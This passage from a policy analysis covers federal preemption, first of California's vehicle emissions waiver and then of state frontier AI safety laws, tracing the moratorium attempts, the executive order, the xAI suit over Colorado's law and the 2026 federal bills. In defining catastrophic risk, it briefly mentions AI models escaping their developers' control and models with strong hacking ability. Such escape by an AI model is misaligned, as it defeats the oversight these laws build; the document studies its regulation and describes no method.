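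Even if the states win on the Clean Air Act, the 1975 energy law may stand in their way. Its preemption clause applies only "when" a federal fuel economy standard is in effect, so Congress did consider here what should happen if the federal rule went away. In 2025, however, Congress abolished the penalties for missing the standards but left the standards on the books. ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle* describes this as part of a wider retreat from federal support for cleaner cars. The standards can apparently still preempt state rules, even though automakers no longer face penalties for missing them.

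### What carmakers did

The 2019 withdrawal divided automakers. In July, before the withdrawal, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed with California to cut greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year, and Volvo joined them later. The Obama-era federal standards required larger cuts, while the standards the Trump administration adopted in 2020 required 1.5 percent a year. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the first four companies and dropped it a few months later.

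General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler went to court on the Trump administration's side. General Motors withdrew from the case in November 2020, shortly after Trump lost the election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed in February 2021. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that General Motors and Toyota were again lobbying for relief from California's rules in 2025.

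A company that plans its models years ahead has to guess which government will prevail, so this was not necessarily opportunism. The five that settled gave up the chance of a weaker standard in exchange for terms that would hold whoever won the lawsuit. The others bet that the federal government would win, and then had to change course when the administration changed. Neither group got the single stable rule that carmakers had asked Congress for in 1967.

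The reversals cost money, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The EPA approved the Advanced Clean Cars program, withdrew part of that approval and then restored it, all before the program's last model year, 2025. A carmaker that cut its electric car spending in 2019 had to catch up in 2022. A carmaker that spent heavily to meet the 2035 target lost the rule that would have pushed its competitors to do the same.

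The 2025 repeals have not settled what carmakers must build. If the states win their case in Oakland, the repealed rules could return, and carmakers would have to meet them after losing the federal subsidies for electric cars. Meanwhile, California has fallen back on its older standards, and in March 2026 the Department of Transportation sued to stop it from enforcing those too. The state responded in May that the department had no standing to sue (Nieves 2026, *California asks judge to toss Trump suit against emissions rules*).

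The federal government caused most of this uncertainty, though supporters of preemption usually blame the states for uncertainty of this kind. It held the power to approve California's rules and kept reversing its decisions, while California's own policy hardly changed.

### The case for ending the exemption

When Trump signed the repeals in 2025, he wrote that the Constitution "does not allow one State special status" to impose an electric car mandate on the whole country. The D.C. Circuit had rejected a version of this claim in 2024, when Ohio and other states argued that Congress must treat all states as equal sovereigns. The objection is stronger politically than legally. Congress in 1967 expected one state to serve as a testing ground, but by May 2025, seventeen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's vehicle standards. California's regulator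 estimated that states following them accounted for almost 40 percent of new car registrations. Rules that cover so much of the market affect what companies build for everyone, but voters in other states cannot vote out the people who wrote them.

The refiners' association argued that buyers across the country would pay for California's electric car quota. Oil industry groups also argued that climate change does not affect California the way smog does. A state can clean its own air by regulating its own cars, but no state can do much alone about the global level of carbon dioxide, so the benefit of a state limit on carbon dioxide from cars goes mostly to people outside the state.

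These arguments support narrowing the exemption more than abolishing it. Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy guide, proposed keeping the waiver for local problems such as ozone and dropping it for climate. Other states' governments adopted California's standards by choice, under a provision that Congress wrote. One of the three waivers that Congress repealed covered heavy trucks' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. Seven of the ten areas with the worst ozone pollution in the country are in California.

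## Attempts to block state AI laws without a federal standard

No federal statute sets safety rules for the most capable AI models, so three states have written their own. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration tried four times to stop states from regulating AI. None of the attempts came with a federal safety standard for the most capable models.

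### The three frontier safety laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing one template. In 2026, New York changed its definition of the companies that bear the heaviest duties to match California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

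All three laws apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the heaviest duties. Only a few models exceed the computing threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

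The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

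A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. It does not need a state's approval to release a model. The developer mostly chooses its own safety standard, and the state can penalize it for breaking that standard or making misleading claims about it.

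The table draws on the statutes in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
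| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

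These three laws are mostly the same. They define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in nearly identical words, and they require developers' frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. New York's law requires developers to explain "in detail" how they handle each one, so a framework that satisfies it should satisfy all three.

Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and all three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The audit that Illinois requires does not violate the other states' laws. The usual test for a direct conflict is whether it is impossible to obey all the laws at once, and nothing in these three statutes makes that impossible.

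The main burden is dealing with three governments. A developer must file similar reports with three agencies, and failing to report a single incident could bring penalties of up to $3 million in total, even for a first violation. The three attorneys general can also disagree about whether the same statement about risk was misleading. The laws may become less alike over time, because New York's regulator can add reporting requirements and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

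The states left room for a federal rule. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, though New York still wants copies of the reports. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if they also require independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore replace the reporting duty in California and New York but no part of the Illinois law. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from regulating in this area, so both accept the argument for uniform rules within their borders.

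### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The moratorium would have stopped California and New York from enforcing the frontier AI laws they later enacted, along with rules on AI in hiring, housing, health care and elections.

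The House version exempted state criminal laws and laws that made AI easier to use. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it would have been nearly impossible to distinguish laws that "regulate" AI from laws that "facilitate" it. The definitions were broad enough to cover almost any software, and private companies could have sued to enforce the ban.

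Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority. But such a bill must deal with the federal budget, and the Senate parliamentarian objected to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then tied the moratorium more closely to a federal program that pays states to extend broadband. The bill added $500 million to the program, but Alvarez argues that the wording put the program's full $42.5 billion at risk for states that kept their AI laws. Cruz's version also dropped the exception for criminal law, so it could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

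Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions. Blackburn soon turned against it, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" until Congress passed protections of its own. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look more unanimous than it was. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz also voted for removal and began looking for another bill. Alvarez, who opposes preemption, attributes the defeat more to poor drafting and the budget rules than to broad support for state AI laws. But better drafting could not have met Blackburn's objection, which was to the lack of any federal protection.

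### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes every year. President Trump called publicly for "one Federal Standard" on AI and objected to leaving companies with fifty different sets of state rules. A few days into the effort, Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that nobody had published the proposed text and that the effort would probably fail. Because the defense bill was outside the budget process, supporters needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. Congress passed the bill in December without preemption.

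Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that month. It directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws in several ways:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and declare states that had them ineligible for some of the money in the broadband program.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications, would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
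- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would explain when its authority over deception displaces state AI laws.

In June 2026, Andy Jung reported for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, creating the task force on January 9. The Commerce Department had not published its list or its funding notice, both due on March 11, and the FCC could not begin until Commerce did. The FTC's statement was more than two months late.

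An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an order is only an instruction to federal officials. An agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject, as the FDA does with its rules on medical devices. Congress probably did not give the FCC power over AI models when it put the agency in charge of telephone, radio and cable services, and under *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the FCC on that question. A president also generally cannot attach conditions to federal grants without authorization from Congress, and the Senate had voted to remove a similar condition on the same broadband program five months before the order.

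The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed each federal move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order itself, but the government can still ask a court to strike down a state law. The task force's job was to find laws that interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. As Jung points out, a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the challenger must prove its case.

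The order does not seem to have discouraged many legislatures. *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026) cites a Future of Privacy Forum finding that by June 2026 states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois enacted its frontier law in July 2026.

### The White House framework of March 2026

In its four-page National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which the order could not do. Under the proposal, states could still enforce generally applicable laws, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. But they could not regulate the development of AI, penalize developers when someone else used their models to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it.

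In return, the framework offered few federal rules. *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, finds that the framework would impose duties on AI developers only for child safety. The framework did not propose safety testing of frontier models before release. Congress would have overridden the three state frontier laws, which regulate development directly, without putting federal rules in their place.

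The article's main legal objection is that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law. The phrase comes from cases about the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's constitutional authority over interstate commerce. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court said a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

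Those cases would give judges little guidance on the framework. The courts considered the burden on interstate commerce, while the White House was concerned with the burden on AI, so a state law could pass the courts' test and fail the framework's. The courts also weighed the burden against the law's benefits, which the framework doesn't mention. A judge who followed the framework literally would count a safety law's burden on developers and ignore any accidents the law prevents.

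Congress could fix the second problem by writing the benefits into the test. Judges would then have to weigh costs and benefits for each state law, with little guidance until the Supreme Court had decided several cases. That could take years. The medical device statute used a much more ordinary word, "requirement", and the Court took until 2008 to settle how far that word protected devices with premarket approval from lawsuits.

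The exception for generally applicable laws has a similar difficulty. Suppose a state makes employers check automated hiring tools for racial bias. The ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the duty to check applies only to those using the software, so a court could classify the law either way. Just Security also accuses AI companies of contradicting themselves by telling legislators that existing law is enough while telling courts, in lawsuits over chatbot harm, that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service.

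The article goes too far in claiming that this exception has no precedent in preemption law. The FDA's rules have long exempted state requirements of general applicability, such as electrical codes, from the device clause. But in *Riegel*, the couple argued that the duty to make products carefully was general because it applies to every manufacturer, and the Court held that the clause preempted it anyway, because nothing in the statute limited the clause to state rules written for devices. If Congress wanted negligence and product liability suits to survive, a savings clause for general laws would need to name them.

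The line between developing AI and using it is also hard to draw. A state might require a company to test its training data for bias before selling a model, or to publish the results of safety tests it chose to run. Both rules take effect when the product reaches the public, but both concern work the company does during development. If Congress bars states from regulating development, companies will have good reason to argue that most safety rules do so.

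### xAI and the Colorado law

The first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under the executive order targeted Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law that required companies to take care that AI systems did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Technology companies criticized its cost, and the legislature had already postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to StateScoop.

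On April 9, 2026, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, arguing that the state's algorithmic discrimination law violated the Constitution. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that the law would require and authorize companies to discriminate by race, sex and religion. That is not a preemption argument, and it would not work against California's SB 53, which does not address discrimination.

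Weiser then agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to pause enforcement while the legislature considered changes. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27. Under the order, even after enforcement begins, the state cannot investigate or penalize violations that occur up to two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI did not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado finished its rules or replaced the law, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

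The legislature moved almost immediately to replace the law. By May 9, both chambers had passed a narrower version, SB 26-189, according to AlgeriaTech (2026). Jung wrote in June that Governor Jared Polis was expected to sign it.

Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, counts the case as the task force's first win and says the court "fully blocked enforcement". That overstates the result, since no judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. The state accepted a pause in enforcement and then changed the law.

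It is hard to know how much the federal government contributed. Colorado was an easy target because Polis had supported the earlier delay and his working group had proposed substantial changes in March. But by late April no legislator had turned that proposal into a bill, and the session was due to end in mid-May, so the suit probably sped up the legislature. A federal lawsuit can evidently weaken a state AI law without a ruling if the state's leaders already have doubts about the law. New York and Illinois, by contrast, completed their frontier laws while the task force was at work.

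### Murphy v. NCAA

Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) limits how it can do so. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorizing betting on sports. When New Jersey repealed its own ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, the NCAA and the professional leagues sued. The Court struck down the federal law. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress can neither order a state legislature to pass a law nor forbid it to pass one.

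The leagues had defended the betting law as ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and regulate private parties. The provision New Jersey challenged did not regulate private parties, he wrote, because it neither gave them a federal right to take bets nor placed federal restrictions on those who did.

A moratorium could be valid even if it is worded as a ban on state enforcement. The airline statute also says that states may not enforce certain laws, but Alito accepted it because in effect it gave airlines a right. Supporters could argue that a moratorium would likewise give companies a federal right to build and sell AI free of state AI laws. That argument would probably succeed for most of the moratorium, since Congress plainly has power to regulate a product sold nationwide.

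The constitutional case for a moratorium is much weaker when it covers a state's rules about itself. Alvarez notes that the 2025 moratorium could have stopped a legislature from deciding how its own judges may use AI to draft opinions. Such a ban would not protect any private company's freedom, so it would be an order to the state, which *Murphy* forbids.

Congress can get around *Murphy* by tying a moratorium to federal money, because a state can refuse the money and keep its laws. But in 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding to make the state expand the program. Threatening to withhold a small new grant is legally much safer than threatening billions of dollars the state already expects, so it mattered whether the 2025 moratorium put $500 million or $42.5 billion at risk.

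### The case for blocking state laws now

Supporters of preemption argue that a patchwork of state rules makes companies spend money on compliance that they could spend on better products. The worry has some basis. Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states, and small companies may not be able to afford lawyers for each state as large ones can. For frontier safety, however, the patchwork so far consists of three similar laws, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most requirements. The California and New York legislatures also found that the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily.

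Bullock favors some preemption but argues that most state AI bills will never pass and that few of those that do will burden developers much. Bullock considers the fear of overregulation reasonable but speculative, like the fear of future AI disasters. Regulating too early can lock in bad rules that are hard to repeal, which is a reason for Congress to act before the states have gone far.

The argument about interstate effects is stronger. Crowell & Moring notes that the state frontier laws reach any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes nearly every major developer in the world. Legislators in Illinois or New York therefore influence how companies elsewhere manage risk, although those companies' customers in other places cannot vote for them. The courts are unlikely to solve this, so if frontier AI needs a single national rule, Congress will probably have to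 write it. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs.

The third argument is that China will catch up with the United States if states keep their own rules, as Trump warned in November 2025. The March framework also describes AI development as having "key foreign policy and national security implications". Compliance could slow American developers, but the state laws as written impose the same duties on a large Chinese developer with users in California, even if the state would find it harder to enforce them. The duties are also light, and having to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within days is unlikely to make a company lose a technological race. The argument would be stronger against a state law that required approval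 before release, but none of the three does.

### The reply from earlier overrides

Opponents of the moratorium answer that Congress has never displaced so much state law without putting something in its place. Bullock looked for a precedent and found only two kinds of override. Some were broad but came with detailed federal regulation, as the device statute did. Others left a field mostly unregulated but were narrow. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, overrode only state laws on "rates, routes, or services" and left alone those on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing.

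Supporters of a moratorium often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access but did not create a federal tax. Alvarez replies that the Act addressed a single, well-defined activity and had an expiration date. The 2025 moratorium also had an expiration date, but it covered nearly every law written specifically for AI.

Bullock attributes the pattern to how hard it is to know in advance which level of government should do what. American homes began to get electricity in the 1880s, when power could travel only a few miles, and cities did most of the regulation. States began taking over in 1907, and Congress began regulating interstate sales in 1935, after long-distance transmission had created a national market and courts had struck down state rules. States still license electricians. If Congress had banned state laws on electricity in 1890, the federal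 government would have had to decide where each town should bury its power lines.

This reply is convincing against a moratorium covering all of AI, but less so against a narrow one. Congress could decide that nobody should regulate a particular part of AI development, as it did for airline fares. Bullock accepts that this can be good policy when legislators understand the laws they are displacing and have decided that neither level of government should regulate. The House and Senate made no such decision in 2025, when the best-known frontier laws did not yet exist.

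Bullock proposes instead that each federal override cover only what the accompanying federal rule covers. A federal law protecting AI whistleblowers would replace only state whistleblower laws for AI companies, and a federal transparency rule would replace only the transparency parts of laws like SB 53. States could still regulate self-driving cars unless Congress regulated those too. Several bills drafted in 2026, including the Great American AI Act, at least tried to pair preemption with federal duties.

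## Federal AI bills that set a national standard

On June 4, 2026, two members of the House released a draft bill that would override state law but, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would also impose federal safety duties on frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favored stricter oversight of AI, wrote that she decided to back the bill after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking ability. Two more members from each party joined them. The text is a discussion draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), meaning its sponsors wanted comments before introducing a bill.

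### What the Great American AI Act would require

The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call (2026), and much of it concerned jobs, education and research. Its frontier safety rules drew heavily on state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one those laws require. Every frontier developer would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time it released the model.

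Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and both federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order compliance.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would become a regulator with a budget of up to $100 million a year. It would license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and each large developer would have to hire one. Audits would take place at least twice a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The auditors would check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk enough.

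*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this draft the best federal framework for frontier AI publicly proposed so far, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules. The Illinois law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them, and the AI company pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Under the draft, CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a lax auditor's license. Bullock also points to xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework describing its safety practices. California has no realistic way to demand more, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

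The draft had weaknesses too. Bullock notes that a developer might comply by hiring an auditor and opening its records, even if it then ignored the auditor's advice. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a company can create serious danger without breaking any law. It also made licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. A victim could still sue the developer, but the main penalty for a careless auditor would be losing its license.

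### The dispute over the three-year override

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as injury suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Like the White House framework of March 2026, the draft separated development from use, but it also defined its terms. "Development" meant what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

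Bullock calls this override "sweeping". No existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no direct precedent. The phrase is narrower than "related to" in the airline statute but broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal junk email law, which covers only state laws that regulate the subject by name. Bullock therefore expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording.

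The main precedent for that approach is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs slaughtered in ways it considered inhumane. The Court struck down the sales ban as applied to those slaughterhouses because it effectively regulated how they operated. Bullock argues that, by the same reasoning, a state law about a finished AI product would be preempted if a company could realistically obey it only by changing how it trains its models.

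On this reading, the clause would almost certainly have overridden several laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock lists a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, the law that replaced Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to document their training data. Bullock thinks the clause might also have overridden state safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's.

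Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a blog post from July 2026, replies that the clause is extremely narrow. Bullock often leaves out the word "model" and writes about laws regulating "AI development", but the clause covers only the development of an AI model, which the draft defines as a set of trained parameters. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is developing an AI product, not a model. Only a few companies train frontier models, while companies and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI systems every year. The post also relies on a savings clause that Bullock mentions only briefly. That clause preserves state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model", including laws on offering products built with one.

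Idaho's law shows how the two readings differ. It requires a company that offers a chatbot to the public to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The company can comply without retraining the model, for example by adding a filter that detects such messages and directs the user to a crisis service. Many chatbot companies could not retrain the model anyway, because another company made it. The duty should therefore survive even under Bullock's test.

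A stricter rule would be a harder case. Suppose Idaho fined a company whenever its chatbot encouraged suicide, and filters failed so often that the company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock's test would then favor preemption, but the savings clause would favor Idaho, because the state would be regulating a product offered to the public. Idaho would have the better argument, though a chatbot company could dispute it in court for years.

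The blog post's argument is also stronger on Texas and Colorado. The Texas attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, and most of the companies that Colorado regulates as developers do not train models. But the two sides agree that the clause would have reached the three state frontier laws, at least part of AB 2013, and some California privacy rules on using personal data for training. Trahan's office gave Roll Call a similar account, listing AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on identifying AI-generated content. The closest provision in the draft to AB 2013 was a pilot program to design a template for documenting models and their data.

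News reports disagreed even about whether the draft would override the frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, while Roll Call reported that it would "federalize" them. Roll Call's account fits the text better, because the draft's definition of development includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which is much of what a safety framework covers. But an incident involving a model already on sale happens after deployment, so the savings clause might have let New York keep its 72-hour reporting deadline.

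Bullock's strongest objection is about laws that states have not yet written. The override would have lasted through 2029, while models became more dangerous and state legislators more willing to act. Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, so Bullock fears that the rules of 2026 would stay in place long after they stopped being adequate. The blog post counts existing laws, which does not address this objection. Few state laws regulate model development today, but states worried about frontier AI are likely to pass more.

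Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans who joined in releasing it, warned that fifty different state laws would help China. Bullock proposed a compromise that would displace only state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting, and thought this would lead many opponents to support the bill or at least stop fighting it.

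### The narrower bill of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan moved much closer to that compromise in seven weeks. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It kept only the frontier safety part of the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

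The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and reporting safety incidents. The bill contains a federal rule on each. States could still protect minors from harmful AI and regulate how people and companies use AI. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its disclosures about training data do not concern catastrophic risk.

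The July bill's override was narrower than the June draft's, but it had no expiration date. States would have recovered their powers after three years under the June draft unless Congress acted, while under the July bill they would have needed Congress to change the law. The July bill would have let state attorneys general sue for the federal penalties unless the U.S. attorney general was already suing over the same violation.

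The bill also dropped the June draft's explicit protection for common-law remedies. It preserved "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", which include ordinary negligence law. But a developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public about a catastrophic risk would impose a new duty of disclosure. The bill would have prevented this argument if it had named injury suits, as the June draft did.

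A victim could have sued a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have needed clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had followed the government's rules would not have been liable.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system, and a developer's duties would depend on its size. Every company that trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents within 72 hours. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed auditor to assess them at least every six months. The safety frameworks would be due one year after the bill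 became law.

The auditor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is flexible, but a company that expected its model to cure diseases or transform the economy could use it to justify considerable risk.

The July bill also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect before any hearing and would last up to 45 days in most cases. The Secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day final order. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

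No federal official, including the president, could stop a model on those grounds in any other way. On June 12, six weeks before the provision, the Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, who thinks the legal basis for that order was questionable, argues that without legislation the government will keep handling serious risks case by case, with no fixed procedure for the company affected.

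### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by first showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same standard, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model first and defend the decision in court later.

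Requiring the government to go to court first protects a company from a mistaken or political order, and Anthropic had just had a model taken off the market with little warning. But a model that can break into computer systems could do great damage while a judge considers the evidence. The government would also have to prove what a new model might do, even though the developer would hold most of the information.

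Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws and would not have required auditors to be licensed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. It would have been harder if the court procedure had replaced the export powers the government used in June, but not if the procedure had only added to them. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would make a stronger one less likely, which is close to Bullock's worry about the June draft.

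Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web. Better wording could narrow the override but would not change the requirement to go to court first.

### Three bills without an override of stronger state laws

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would give the federal government power over frontier models and let states be stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

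| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main federal control | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards and power to block release |
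| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill without its Republican co-author | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The June draft and the July bill would both have overridden state laws to create a national standard. Trahan's revised bill makes the federal rules a floor, so a developer would have to comply with them and with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. That would mean more paperwork, but a state could respond to a danger that federal regulators had missed.

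The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. In October, the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. The group gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Schiff's bill would write model approval into law, so it would no longer depend on one administration's policy.

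The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of these bills. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, so the government would not have to rely on auditors hired by developers. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people directing the work.

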